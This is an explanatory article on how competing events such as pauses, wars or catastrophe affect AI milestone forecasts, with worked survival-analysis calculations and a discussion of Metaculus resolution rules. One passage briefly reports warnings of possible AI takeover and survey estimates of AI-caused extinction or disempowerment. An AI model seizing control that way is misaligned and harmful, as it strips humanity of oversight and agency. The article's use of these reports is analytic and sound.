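# Competing risks and conditional resolution in forecasts about advanced AI

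## How AI forecasts are made, and what can happen before the forecast event

A typical forecast about advanced AI is "a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030". It has a milestone (the event being forecast), a date and a probability. It does not specify how to treat the 50% if something else happens first.

Suppose three forecasters each give a 50% chance that an AI milestone will be reached by a certain deadline. In 2028, the United States and China agree to pause the training of more capable systems, and the pause outlasts the deadline. The first forecaster had already accounted for a possible pause in the 50%, as one of the ways the milestone could fail to arrive, so that forecast stands. The second meant 50% provided that nobody stopped the work, and would now call the forecast void. The third was estimating how many years of research the milestone would take, and would move the date back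 by the length of the pause. The three may agree entirely about the technology and differ only in how their forecasts treat a pause.

The pause is an example of an intervening event, which is anything that comes before the milestone and prevents it, delays it, or makes it impossible to tell whether it happened. Statisticians have studied a closely related problem, called competing risks, since the eighteenth century, and much of what they learned applies to AI.

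### Where the forecasts come from

Most published forecasts of advanced AI come from expert surveys, timeline models, forecasting platforms or prediction markets.

Survey researchers ask many specialists the same questions and report the median, or middle, answer, as Katja Grace and colleagues did with AI researchers in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives the survey's median date for high-level machine intelligence as 2047. This term means machines that outperform humans at every task. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to adopt the technology, was 2116. According to the review, framing the question differently, while keeping the same definition, can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. The exact dates therefore deserve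 little weight, even without considering a possible pause in AI development.

A timeline model extends a measured trend to a threshold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated its model in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) set the threshold at an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their preferred method is to estimate how many times faster AI already makes those engineers, subtract one, calculate how long the result takes to double, and project that growth forward until it reaches the Automated Coder's level. For example, a 1.5-fold speed-up gives a starting quantity of 0.5, and two doublings raise it to 2, which corresponds to a threefold speed-up.

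In November the group turned to a harder milestone, an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think it will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Readers who want the chance of reaching the milestone, allowing for a possible slowdown, have to work it out separately.

Forecasting platforms collect probabilities from the public. Metaculus takes the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, and records each user's accuracy. In early December 2026, the estimate from about 1,900 forecasters on its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, which is close to the example's "50% by 2030".

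In a prediction market, people trade contracts for real or play money instead of stating a probability. If a contract pays $1 when the milestone is reached by the deadline and nothing otherwise, a price of 40 cents corresponds to a probability of about 40%, because a trader who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying.

Unlike surveys and models, forecasting platforms and prediction markets need someone to eventually decide whether the milestone happened, because they have to score or pay their users. Their questions therefore come with written rules, and the problems caused by intervening events are easiest to see in those questions.

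### From a proposed question to a score

Any registered Metaculus user can propose a question, which volunteer moderators then review. The most important part of a question is its resolution rule, the written rule for settling it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source, and plan for the possibility that the source stops publishing. They also recommend a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitely if the event had happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does badly on this test, since nobody has specified how to tell such a goal from one the creators supplied.

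Once the question opens, users can forecast and revise until the close date. Moderators discourage changes to the wording after the question opens because people have already made forecasts based on it. The resolution date, when staff expect to have the answer, is often a guess. Staff resolve a yes-or-no question as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. They use Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, and they annul a question when the facts are clear but events have overturned an assumption behind it. Forecasters receive no score for ambiguous or annulled questions.

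Many of those assumptions go unstated, as Metaculus concedes, and even a well-made question rarely covers every outcome. The question-writing guide *best practices* describes a question that was to resolve positively if a reputable journal article found commercial speech recognition more accurate than human listeners. That rule doesn't cover an article that finds this in a few domains and the opposite in most others.

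When staff settle a question as Yes or No, a formula turns each forecast into a number. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. A perfect forecast earns zero and all others earn less, so higher is better. Take a forecaster who believes that a milestone has an 80% chance, and who is wondering whether to report 50%, 80% or 90%:

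| Reported probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Average Brier score expected | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not | Average log score expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.54 |

Under both formulas, the forecaster expects to score best by reporting the 80% they actually believe. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Some natural-looking formulas are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows that if the score were the probability given to the correct outcome, forecasters would gain by exaggerating. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident errors. If an event does not happen, having forecast 99.9% instead of 99% worsens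 the Brier score only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.998, but lowers the logarithmic score from −4.6 to −6.9.

Both formulas need a definite outcome. Neither has an entry for a question that a pause or a closed platform has cut short.

### Events that prevent, delay or hide the milestone

Human extinction, or a lasting collapse of industrial society, would prevent the milestone. A forecaster should count such a future as one without the milestone, at the deadline and at every later date. These possibilities are part of current debate. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, warned in November 2026 of a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months. Of the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey, 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.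 Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

Subtracting either figure from a forecast for 2030 would be wrong, because much of the danger the respondents had in mind may come after human-level AI, and only an earlier catastrophe can prevent human-level AI from being developed. The milestone's wording also matters, because the Metaculus question is about a system that someone has devised, tested and publicly announced. An AI takeover might show that a sufficiently capable system existed but leave nobody to test or announce it.

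A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would delay the milestone. Users of Metaculus list a war over Taiwan, strong US regulation and a loss of funding among the factors that bear on their question. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that the present trajectory of investment and improvement will persist, but they name several things that could disrupt it, including a technical plateau, tighter credit and a public backlash. A slowdown, meaning a deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development, would also delay the milestone, as would a pause, which is a slowdown that stops development for a time. Christiano called for a pause in the same interview in which he gave his warning. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race", that follow from roughly the same premises.

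A competing event is an intervening event after which the milestone can no longer happen within the terms of the question. After a delay, the milestone can still happen, so the forecaster has to estimate how long the delay will last and how quickly work will pick up again. The same pause can be a delay for one question and a competing event for another, depending on the deadline. For example, a pause from 2028 to 2033 is only a delay in a forecast of when the milestone will happen, but it rules out the milestone happening by 2030 as firmly as extinction would.

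Other events don't change how likely the milestone is but remove the means of recognising it. For example, the maintainers of a test may retire it, a forecasting platform may close, or the company whose announcement was to settle the question may change its definition of general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. A question that ties a 2030 milestone to a 2026 benchmark may well outlast the benchmark. If the question can't be settled for such reasons, it would be a mistake to count the milestone as not reached, since it may have been reached without anyone being able to confirm it.

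### From smallpox to competing risks

*Mathematical epidemiology* traces the first approach to competing risks to John Graunt, who in 1662 used London's weekly records of deaths to compare the dangers of different diseases. In 1760, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli posed the classic version of the problem when he asked how much longer people would live if smallpox disappeared. He wanted to show that inoculation with material from a smallpox case was worth the risk, since it sometimes killed but usually gave lifelong immunity after a mild infection. His memoir was printed in 1766 (Dietz and Heesterbeek, 2002, *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*).

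Bernoulli had to calculate how many people would survive in a world without smallpox, because nobody could observe one. He used a table of deaths by the astronomer Edmond Halley and assumed that each year smallpox attacked one in eight of the people who had not yet had it, and killed one in eight of those it attacked. Of 1,300 newborns, 565 reached the age of 25 with smallpox in the world, and 644 would have reached it without. Life expectancy at birth would have risen from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months. The tables in Bernoulli and Blower (2004), *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*, a modern reprint, show that smallpox had killed about 98 of the children by the age of 24, yet removing it adds only about 80 survivors at that age, because other diseases would have killed some of those 98 by then. A forecast that assumes no pause in AI development has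 to make the same allowance, since a war or a catastrophe could still happen before the forecast event.

Pension actuaries met the problem again in the nineteenth century, with railway workers who might die or might first become too ill to work. The name "competing risks" came from the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1950, according to Seal (1977), in *Multiple decrements or competing risks*. The actuaries argued bitterly about what it meant to remove one cause from the calculation. One of them objected that removing one cause might change the others, an objection that had already been raised about smallpox. It matters for AI because rapid progress may itself cause a pause.

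The standard modern example of competing risks is a patient who dies of something else before a relapse. *No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) examines 1,406 patients who had bone marrow transplants for acute myeloid leukaemia, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died in remission. Those 343 deaths are competing events because they rule out a later relapse. A common mistake is to treat them as censoring, which means that observation ended before the outcome was known. A patient who moves abroad is censored, for example, because they may still relapse without the doctors knowing. Treating the deaths as censoring gives an estimated chance of relapse of about 13% and 15% in the study's two age groups, compared with 10.9% and 14.0% when death is treated as a competing event.

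The higher figures apply to a hypothetical world in which nobody dies in remission. Older patients more often died before they could relapse, but these figures encouraged the false explanation that they were more often cured. Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, find the same pattern outside medicine, for example with borrowers who repay a loan early and so can no longer default. They cite an analysis of 100 publications, nearly half of which used a method unsuited to competing risks.

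Statisticians describe these situations using the hazard, the rate at which an event happens at a given moment among cases where neither it nor a competing event has happened yet. Bernoulli's one in eight per year is the hazard of catching smallpox. He keeps it constant, but the number of new infections falls from 137 in the first year of life to fewer than five in the twenty-fourth, because so few children remain who have not had the disease. A pause in AI development lowers the hazard of the milestone, perhaps almost to zero, and the hazard rises again when the pause ends. Some medical writers would also call the pause a competing risk. *Standard and competing risk analysis of the effect of albuminuria*, for example, extends the term to events that only change the probability of the outcome. The narrower usage is safer for a forecast with a date, because it distinguishes a postponed milestone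 from an impossible one.

A retired test or a closed platform looks more like censoring. But standard methods assume that censored cases are representative of those still under observation, and that assumption often fails for benchmarks. People tend to abandon a test once AI systems have nearly mastered it, when a milestone tied to that test is likely to be close.

AI also differs from medicine in having only one history. Putter and Andersen could count relapses among 1,406 patients. A forecaster who puts the hazard of human-level AI at 2% a month has no such count, because the "cases" are imagined futures. The statistical methods can keep these judgements consistent with one another, but the forecaster still has to supply the numbers.

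## The different probabilities that one forecast can mean, and how to calculate them

Suppose a forecaster puts the hazard of a milestone at 0.20 a year, and the combined hazard of all competing events, such as extinction or a permanent collapse of industry, at 0.10 a year. Both hazards are constant and neither affects the other. The forecaster could correctly give the chance of the milestone within five years as 52%, 63% or 70%, depending on what the question means.

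### From two hazards to the actual-world probability

A hazard is a rate. At 0.20 a year, the chance of the milestone happening on a single day is almost exactly 0.20 divided by 365. The chance over a whole year is less than 20%, because futures in which the milestone has already happened drop out and the hazard applies only to those that remain. If nothing else could interfere, the chance within a year would be 1 − e^(−0.20), or 18.1%, where e is about 2.718. *Estimating and comparing adverse event probabilities* (Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues, 2020) applies the same conversion, 1 − e^(−hazard × time), to the side effects of drugs.

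When more than one type of event is possible, each type has its own hazard, which statisticians call a cause-specific hazard and write as h_k(t). Here t is the time and k is the type of event, 1 for the milestone and 2 for a competing event. The hazard h_k(t) is the chance that event k happens in a very short interval after t, given that neither event has happened before t, divided by the length of the interval. The milestone's hazard at t therefore excludes futures in which industry has already collapsed.

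Overall survival, S(t), is the chance that neither event has happened by time t. The name comes from medicine and can mislead here, since a future in which the milestone arrived and everyone is well does not count as "surviving". Both hazards reduce S(t), so they add up:

S(t) = e^(−(0.20 + 0.10)t)

After five years this is e^(−1.5), or 22%. The chance that at least one of the two events has happened is the remaining 78%.

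The actual-world probability, which statisticians call the cumulative incidence, combines survival with the milestone's own hazard:

F_k(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) h_k(u) du

F_k(t), the cumulative incidence of event k, is the chance that event k happens by time t with no other event before it. For event k to happen at a moment u between now (time 0) and t, nothing can have happened earlier, which has probability S(u), and event k must then happen in the next instant, which has probability h_k(u) du. The integral adds up the products of these two probabilities over all the moments from 0 to t. *Competing risks as a multi-state model*, which explains the formula in the same way, calls cumulative incidence "a rather unfortunate name" because it sounds like an accumulated hazard.

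For constant hazards, the integral has a simple solution, which Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, use in a hypothetical drug trial:

F₁(t) = h₁ / (h₁ + h₂) × (1 − e^(−(h₁ + h₂)t))

In the example, F₁(5) = 0.20/0.30 × (1 − e^(−1.5)) = 0.667 × 0.777 = 0.518, or 52%. There is a 78% chance that the milestone or a competing event happens within five years. At every moment the milestone is twice as likely as a competing event, so it accounts for two thirds of the 78%. The other third, 26%, is the chance that a competing event happens first within the five years.

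Because S(u) depends on both hazards, an actual-world forecast can change substantially even if the forecaster's view of the technology does not. If the competing hazard doubles to 0.20, the chance of the milestone within five years falls from 52% to 43%. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) warns of the same effect in medicine, where fewer patients may die of cancer simply because more of them die of something else. Similarly, lowering one hazard raises the chance of the competing events. In the trial imagined by Koller and colleagues, a drug that halves the hazard of one cause of death and leaves the others unchanged increases the share of patients who eventually die of those other causes. Likewise, if AI research turned out to be harder and the milestone's hazard fell to 0.10, the chance that a competing event comes first within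 the five years would rise from 26% to 32%, even though the competing hazard had not changed.

### The same calculation in a spreadsheet

Few forecasters believe the hazard of advanced AI is constant, and when hazards vary there is usually no simple formula for the probability. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, describe a procedure for patient data that takes the share of patients who have had no event of any kind at the start of each interval, multiplies it by the chance of the event of interest in that interval, and adds the results.

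A forecaster can do the same with years. If neither the milestone nor a competing event has happened before a given year, the chance that one of them happens during it is 1 − e^(−0.30), or 25.9%. Two thirds of that, 17.3%, is the chance that the milestone happens first, and one third, 8.6%, is the chance that a competing event does. In a spreadsheet, column B can hold the milestone's hazard, column C the competing hazard, and column D the probability that nothing has happened by the start of the year. The probability that the milestone happens first, and in that year, is then D × B/(B+C) × (1 − EXP(−(B+C))). For the competing event, C replaces B in the numerator. The next year's D is D × EXP(−(B+C)).

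| Year | Still open at start | Milestone during year | Competing event during year | Still open at end | Actual-world probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 17.3% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 17.3% |
| 2 | 74.1% | 12.8% | 6.4% | 54.9% | 30.1% |
| 3 | 54.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% | 40.7% | 39.6% |
| 4 | 40.7% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 30.1% | 46.6% |
| 5 | 30.1% | 5.2% | 2.6% | 22.3% | 51.8% |

At the end of any year, all the milestone and competing entries so far, plus the share still open, must add up to 100%. The R Project, which maintains the statistical language R, explains this check by saying "each person has to be somewhere". The check will not catch the common mistake of entering the hazards 0.20 and 0.10 directly as yearly probabilities, which gives 55% instead of 52%. This shortcut is accurate enough with monthly steps and each hazard divided by twelve.

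The spreadsheet is most useful when the milestone's hazard rises. Suppose it is 0.05 in the first year, then 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35, while the competing hazard stays at 0.10. The milestone's hazards still add up to 1.00 over the five years, as when each was 0.20, but the actual-world probability is now 47%. In the opposite order, from 0.35 down to 0.05, it is 55%. The rising order gives a lower probability because the competing event has more time to happen first.

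Stegherr and colleagues compared the two simplifications, assuming constant hazards and ignoring competing events, in simulations and in a leukaemia trial with 200 patients. Ignoring competing events distorted the estimates more than wrongly assuming constant hazards. In the trial, the constant-hazard formula that included competing events came close to the best available estimate, even though the hazards were visibly not constant. This gives some support for using that formula when a forecaster has only rough numbers. But AI forecasts often involve steep acceleration, and a spread of 47% to 55% is wide enough to justify the extra columns.

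### What the other percentages count

We can calculate all the other answers from the same two hazards. Suppose we sort 1,000 possible futures by what happens in the next five years. In some, a competing event comes first, and we can divide these by whether the milestone would otherwise have arrived within those five years.

| What happens within five years | Futures |
|---|---|
| The milestone, and no competing event | 383 |
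| The milestone, followed by a competing event | 135 |
| A competing event, without which the milestone would have arrived in time | 114 |
| A competing event, without which the milestone would still not have arrived in time | 145 |
| Neither | 223 |

The hazards are independent, so most of these numbers come from multiplying probabilities. Considered alone, the milestone has a 1 − e^(−0.20 × 5) = 0.632 chance of arriving within five years. The chance of no competing event in that time is e^(−0.5) = 0.607. Multiplying the two gives the 383 futures with a milestone and no competing event. Likewise, 0.368 × 0.393 gives the 145 with a competing event and no milestone, and 0.368 × 0.607 gives the 223 with neither. In the remaining 249, both events were due within five years. The milestone comes first in 518 futures altogether, so it comes first in 518 − 383 = 135 of these 249, and the competing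 event comes first in the other 114.

| Probability of the milestone within five years | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With every event free to happen (actual-world) | (383 + 135) / 1,000 | 52% |
| If competing events were somehow prevented (no-intervention) | (383 + 135 + 114) / 1,000 | 63% |
| Given that no competing event comes first | (383 + 135) / (383 + 135 + 223) | 70% |
| Given no competing event in the whole five years | 383 / (383 + 223) | 63% |

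The chance that either kind of event happens is 78%, which counts every future except the last 223. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, call this a composite outcome. Unlike the other probabilities, this one answers questions such as whether the next five years will bring either human-level AI or a catastrophe.

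The no-intervention probability includes the 114 futures that would have reached the milestone in time if a competing event had not come first, just as Bernoulli counted the children who would have survived without smallpox. The 70% is calculated by discarding all 259 futures in which a competing event came first. It is higher than the no-intervention probability because the discarded futures tend to have late milestones. A later milestone leaves more time for a competing event to come first. Only 114 of the 259, or 44%, would have reached the milestone in time.

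This makes the 70% easy to misread. Cabarrou, Dalenc and colleagues (2018), in *Focus on an infrequently used quantity in the context of competing risks*, advise reading the conditional probability only alongside the cumulative incidence. As the deadline moves further away, the conditional probability climbs towards 100% whatever the competing hazard, because eventually the only futures left are ones where the milestone came first. Allignol's program for calculating it includes an example with 241 patients who had a blood disorder that sometimes turns into cancer. Among the older half, the conditional probability of cancer reaches 100% after about 24 years, when the last patient still under observation dies without it. But in the whole group, more than twice as many patients died without cancer as developed it.

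"Given no competing event in the whole five years" is a stricter condition than the similar-sounding "given that no competing event comes first", because it also excludes the 135 futures in which a competing event follows the milestone. The probability under the stricter condition matches the no-intervention probability only because the hazards are independent. Suppose that reaching the milestone raised the hazard of a catastrophe from 0.10 to 0.40 a year. The actual-world probability would still be 52% and the no-intervention probability 63%, since nothing before the milestone has changed. But the number of futures with a milestone and no catastrophe within the five years would fall from 383 to 176, and the conditional probability would fall to 176 / (176 + 223), or 44%. "Assuming no catastrophe by 2031" is therefore a poor substitute for "assuming no catastrophe first" for anyone who expects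 advanced AI to be dangerous. A pause provoked by rapid AI progress would also break the independence.

The no-intervention probability is also difficult to define because it depends on how the competing events are prevented. Koller and colleagues give the example of a world without deaths from lung cancer. If a new drug prevented those deaths, deaths from heart disease would stay much the same, but if everyone gave up smoking, deaths from heart disease would fall too. A world without a war over Taiwan is ambiguous in the same way. Relations might have improved, or chip makers might have moved their factories elsewhere, and AI would not necessarily progress at the same speed in both cases. Koller and colleagues add that data on which event came first cannot show whether the hazards are independent.

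Gorfine and Nevo (2026), in *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, argue that a world without competing events is often impossible or scientifically uninformative. That seems too strict when the competing event is a pause in AI development. A government deciding whether to negotiate a pause needs to know how soon the milestone would arrive without one, and a world in which nobody pauses is easy to imagine. Their objection is stronger for a forecast that excludes every war, recession and disaster at once. Forecasters should name the events they are excluding and, if they want a good score, also check which probability the resolution rule rewards.

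### Medians that move or disappear

Many forecasts give a date with a 50% chance instead of a probability for a fixed deadline. The no-intervention median is the time at which 1 − e^(−0.20t) equals 0.5, which is ln 2 / 0.20, or 3.5 years (ln is the natural logarithm). The actual-world median is the time at which 0.667 × (1 − e^(−0.30t)) equals 0.5. At that time e^(−0.30t) is 0.25, so t is ln 4 / 0.30, or 4.6 years. Counting from December 2026, the same beliefs give a median in mid-2030 if nothing intervenes and in mid-2031 in the actual world.

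A forecaster might also answer "if it happens, when?" Among futures in which the milestone comes before any competing event, half reach it within ln 2 / 0.30 ≈ 2.3 years, by early 2029. This is the earliest of the three dates because competing events have removed many of the slower futures. A forecaster who comes to think competing events are more likely will therefore give an earlier date, even if their view of the milestone itself hasn't changed.

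The actual-world median can also fail to exist. As Llopis-Cardona, Armero and Sanfélix-Gimeno (2021) point out in *Reflection on modern methods*, the cumulative incidence levels off over time at the total chance that the milestone ever comes first. With constant hazards, that limit is h₁ / (h₁ + h₂), which is 67% in the example. If the competing hazard were 0.25 instead of 0.10, the limit would be 0.20/0.45, or 44%. The actual-world probability would be 40% after five years and would never reach 50%, so it would have no median. The no-intervention median would still be 3.5 years. Whenever the competing hazard stays above the milestone's, "there is a 50% chance by 2030" can be true only if somebody has prevented the competing events.

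Espuny-Pujol (2026), in *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks*, reports that after 25 years, 24.1% of patients with the blood disorder in Allignol's example had developed cancer, 60.2% had died without it, and 15.8% had done neither. Even if all the remaining patients later developed cancer, the total would be about 40%, so there is no time by which half of the patients develop it. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks a milestone has less than a 50% chance of ever happening can't give a median date, but can still give the probability that it happens by each deadline and the probability that it never happens.

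### Why treating competing events as censoring gives too high a figure

The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the standard method for estimating survival when some patients leave a study early, or are "censored". Each time the event happens, the statistician multiplies the surviving share by the fraction of patients still under observation who did not have it. Patients who leave are left out of later calculations. One minus the final share is the estimated chance of the event. This works for censored patients, who could still relapse after leaving, but not for patients who no longer can, such as the transplant patients who died in remission.

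Espuny-Pujol shows the effect with 100 imaginary patients, followed for six years. First, 40 of them die without a relapse. Then 30 of the remaining 60 relapse, and the other 30 reach the end with neither event. The chance of a relapse is 30%, because 30 of the 100 patients relapsed. Treating the deaths as censoring gives an estimate of 50%, because it counts the relapses as 30 out of 60. This amounts to assuming that half of the 40 patients who died would otherwise have relapsed.

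If the 30 relapses come first and the 40 deaths later, the estimate for relapse is correct, but the estimate for death without relapse is too high. It is 57%, because 40 of the remaining 70 patients die, when the true figure is 40%. Espuny-Pujol proves that if at least two types of event occurred in a study, the estimate for at least one of them is wrong at the end of the study.

With the forecaster's two hazards, one minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 63%, which is the no-intervention probability. The actual-world probability is 52%. The difference comes from the 114 futures in which a competing event prevented the milestone. Jeanselme and colleagues prove more generally that the error, as a share of the inflated figure, equals the chance that a competing event came first, among cases in which the event of interest would otherwise have happened by the deadline. Here that is 114 out of 632,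 or 18%. A quick way to spot the mistake is to make the same calculation for the competing event, which gives 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39.3%. Adding the milestone's 63.2% gives 102.5%, which is impossible when only one of them can come first.

A forecaster who simulates thousands of futures can make this mistake without explicitly using the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Some simulated futures will end in a competing event before the milestone. The estimated probability of the milestone is 52% if the forecaster counts these as futures without the milestone, 63% if they censor them at the time of the competing event, and 70% if they delete them. Each figure is a valid answer to some question, but only the 52% is a forecast of what will happen.

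The error ranged from 0.4 to 14.6 percentage points in six medical datasets that Espuny-Pujol examined. In two of them, competing events made up about 40% of all events, yet the errors were 7.7 and 0.4 points. About nine in ten patients in the dataset with the smaller error had neither event during the study, so few deaths or transplants could have prevented the outcome being studied. The error also tends to be small in short-range AI forecasts. If the annual hazard is 0.20 for the forecast event and 0.10 for the competing event, the no-intervention and actual-world probabilities are 18.1% and 17.3% for the first year, but 86% and 63% by the tenth.

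### A pause that delays the milestone

So far, the 0.10 hazard has been the hazard of events that permanently rule out the milestone. Now suppose it is the hazard of a two-year pause, which can happen only once. The milestone's hazard is zero during the pause and returns to 0.20 afterwards.

The illness-death model from statistics suits this case. Llopis-Cardona and colleagues describe its three states as healthy, ill and dead. A healthy person may die directly or fall ill first and die later. For AI, the three states are "no pause yet", "a pause has begun" and "milestone reached". A competing-risks model is the special case in which moving from the second state to the third is impossible. In the illness-death model, the hazard of leaving the second state can depend on the time since entering it. Modelling a pause requires this, because the hazard is zero for the first two years and 0.20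 from then on.

The milestone can now arrive by either of two routes. In 51.8% of futures it arrives within five years with no pause before it, exactly as before. In other futures a pause begins at some time u, work resumes at u + 2, and 3 − u years remain before the deadline. After a pause that begins at the end of the first year, for example, two years remain, and the chance of reaching the milestone in them is 1 − e^(−0.40), or 33%. A pause that begins after the third year outlasts the deadline. Adding up all the possible starting times gives:

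∫₀³ 0.10 e^(−0.30u) × (1 − e^(−0.20(3 − u))) du = 0.198 − 0.142 = 0.056

The 0.198 is the chance that a pause begins within the first three years, and the 0.142 is the chance that one begins then and the milestone is not reached by the deadline. The difference, 5.6%, is the chance that a pause begins in those years but the milestone is still reached by the deadline. Adding this to the 51.8% gives an actual-world probability of about 57%.

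| What the 0.10 hazard represents | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Median | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no-intervention) | 63% | 86% | 3.5 years | 100% |
| A single two-year pause | 57% | 83% | 4.1 years | 100% |
| A competing event | 52% | 63% | 4.6 years | 67% |

After five years, the pause lowers the probability by about half as much as a permanent competing event would. After ten years, the pause lowers it by only about four percentage points (from 86.5% to 82.5%), while the competing event lowers it by 23. A forecaster who counts every possible pause as a permanent failure will therefore give probabilities that are slightly too low for near deadlines and far too low for distant ones.

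The five-year figure depends on the assumptions about the pause. It is 60% with a one-year pause and 52% with any pause of five years or more, because every such pause lasts beyond the deadline. If a two-year slowdown halves the milestone's hazard instead of stopping progress, the figure is 61%. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the two-year pause and the hazard restarts at 0.30 instead of its old level, the figure is 59%.

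Changing the competing event into a pause affects only the actual-world probability. The no-intervention probability is still 63%, and the probability given that no pause comes first is still 70%, because neither depends on what happens after a pause begins. Two forecasters who agree on "63% if nobody pauses" may therefore disagree about the actual-world probability if one expects a pause to end within two years and the other expects it to last.

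## When a pause is itself a response to AI progress

The calculations so far assume that the hazard of a pause is independent of how fast AI is advancing. This is implausible, because rapid progress leads people to call for a pause and also brings the milestone nearer.

In 2026, fast AI progress led people at leading AI companies to seek a slowdown. In July, 1,386 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Their reason was that the companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". In September, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, OpenAI's head Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown because of rapid advances, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. On 30 November, Amodei said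 that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei's main worry was that AI might soon improve itself without human involvement. Most of these were only calls for a slowdown, and six weeks is a short delay.

Fast AI progress probably also makes accidents and conflicts more likely, because companies have less time to secure each system before releasing it and rival states have more reason to fear falling behind. *Teaching Models To Survive* (Alberge, Maladière et al., 2024) notes that competing risks are seldom independent, since cancer and heart disease, for example, share risk factors such as age and inflammation.

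### A fast world and a slow world

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI progress is fast. If it is fast, the hazard of the milestone is 0.40 a year and the hazard of a pause is 0.20. If it is slow, the milestone's hazard is 0.05 and nobody pauses. A pause before the milestone permanently prevents it, and the hazard of a pause stays the same after the milestone. The two hazards are independent in each case, and are connected only because both are higher when progress is fast.

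In the fast world, the chance that the milestone comes first within five years is 0.40/0.60 × (1 − e^(−3)), or 63.3%, and the chance that a pause comes first is half that, 31.7%. If nobody could pause, the chance of the milestone would be 1 − e^(−2), or 86.5%. The chance of no pause in the whole five years is e^(−1), or 36.8%, so the chance of a milestone and no pause is 0.865 × 0.368, or 31.8%. In the slow world, the only calculation is 1 − e^(−0.25), which gives a 22.1% chance of the milestone. Out of 10,000 possible futures, half of them fast, this gives:

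| What happens within five years | Fast | Slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The milestone, and no pause | 1,590 | 1,106 | 2,696 |
| The milestone, followed by a pause | 1,577 | 0 | 1,577 |
| A pause, without which the milestone would have arrived in time | 1,156 | 0 | 1,156 |
| A pause, without which the milestone would still not have arrived in time | 428 | 0 | 428 |
| Neither | 249 | 3,894 | 4,143 |

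The forecaster can now calculate five different probabilities of the milestone:

| Probability of the milestone within five years | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With pauses free to happen (actual-world) | (2,696 + 1,577) / 10,000 | 43% |
| If pauses were prevented (no-intervention) | (2,696 + 1,577 + 1,156) / 10,000 | 54% |
| Given that no pause comes first | (2,696 + 1,577) / (10,000 − 1,156 − 428) | 51% |
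| Given no pause in the whole five years | 2,696 / (2,696 + 4,143) | 39% |
| Given a pause at some time in the five years | 1,577 / (1,577 + 1,156 + 428) | 50% |

A forecaster needs to calculate the probability in each world separately and then average the results. Averaging the hazards instead, to 0.225 for the milestone and 0.10 for a pause, gives an actual-world probability of 56%, which is 13 points too high.

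### Why pauses seem to help

In this example, a pause can only block the milestone, and preventing pauses would raise the milestone's chance from 43% to 54%. Yet the milestone has a 50% chance in futures with a pause and a 39% chance in futures without one, so someone who saw only these last two figures might wrongly conclude that a pause makes the milestone more likely.

The comparison is misleading because a pause is evidence of fast progress. Progress is fast in every future with a pause, but in only 27% of those without one. The 39% is therefore an average over mostly slow futures, in which the milestone was unlikely anyway. Among fast futures, the milestone has an 86% chance without a pause and a 50% chance with one, so comparing only those futures correctly shows that a pause makes the milestone less likely.

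In all 1,577 futures with both a milestone and a pause, the milestone came first, so the pause can't have helped to bring it about. If the condition were "given a pause before the milestone", the probability of the milestone would be zero. A question that specifies only "a pause by 2031" combines pauses that blocked the milestone with pauses that were responses to it.

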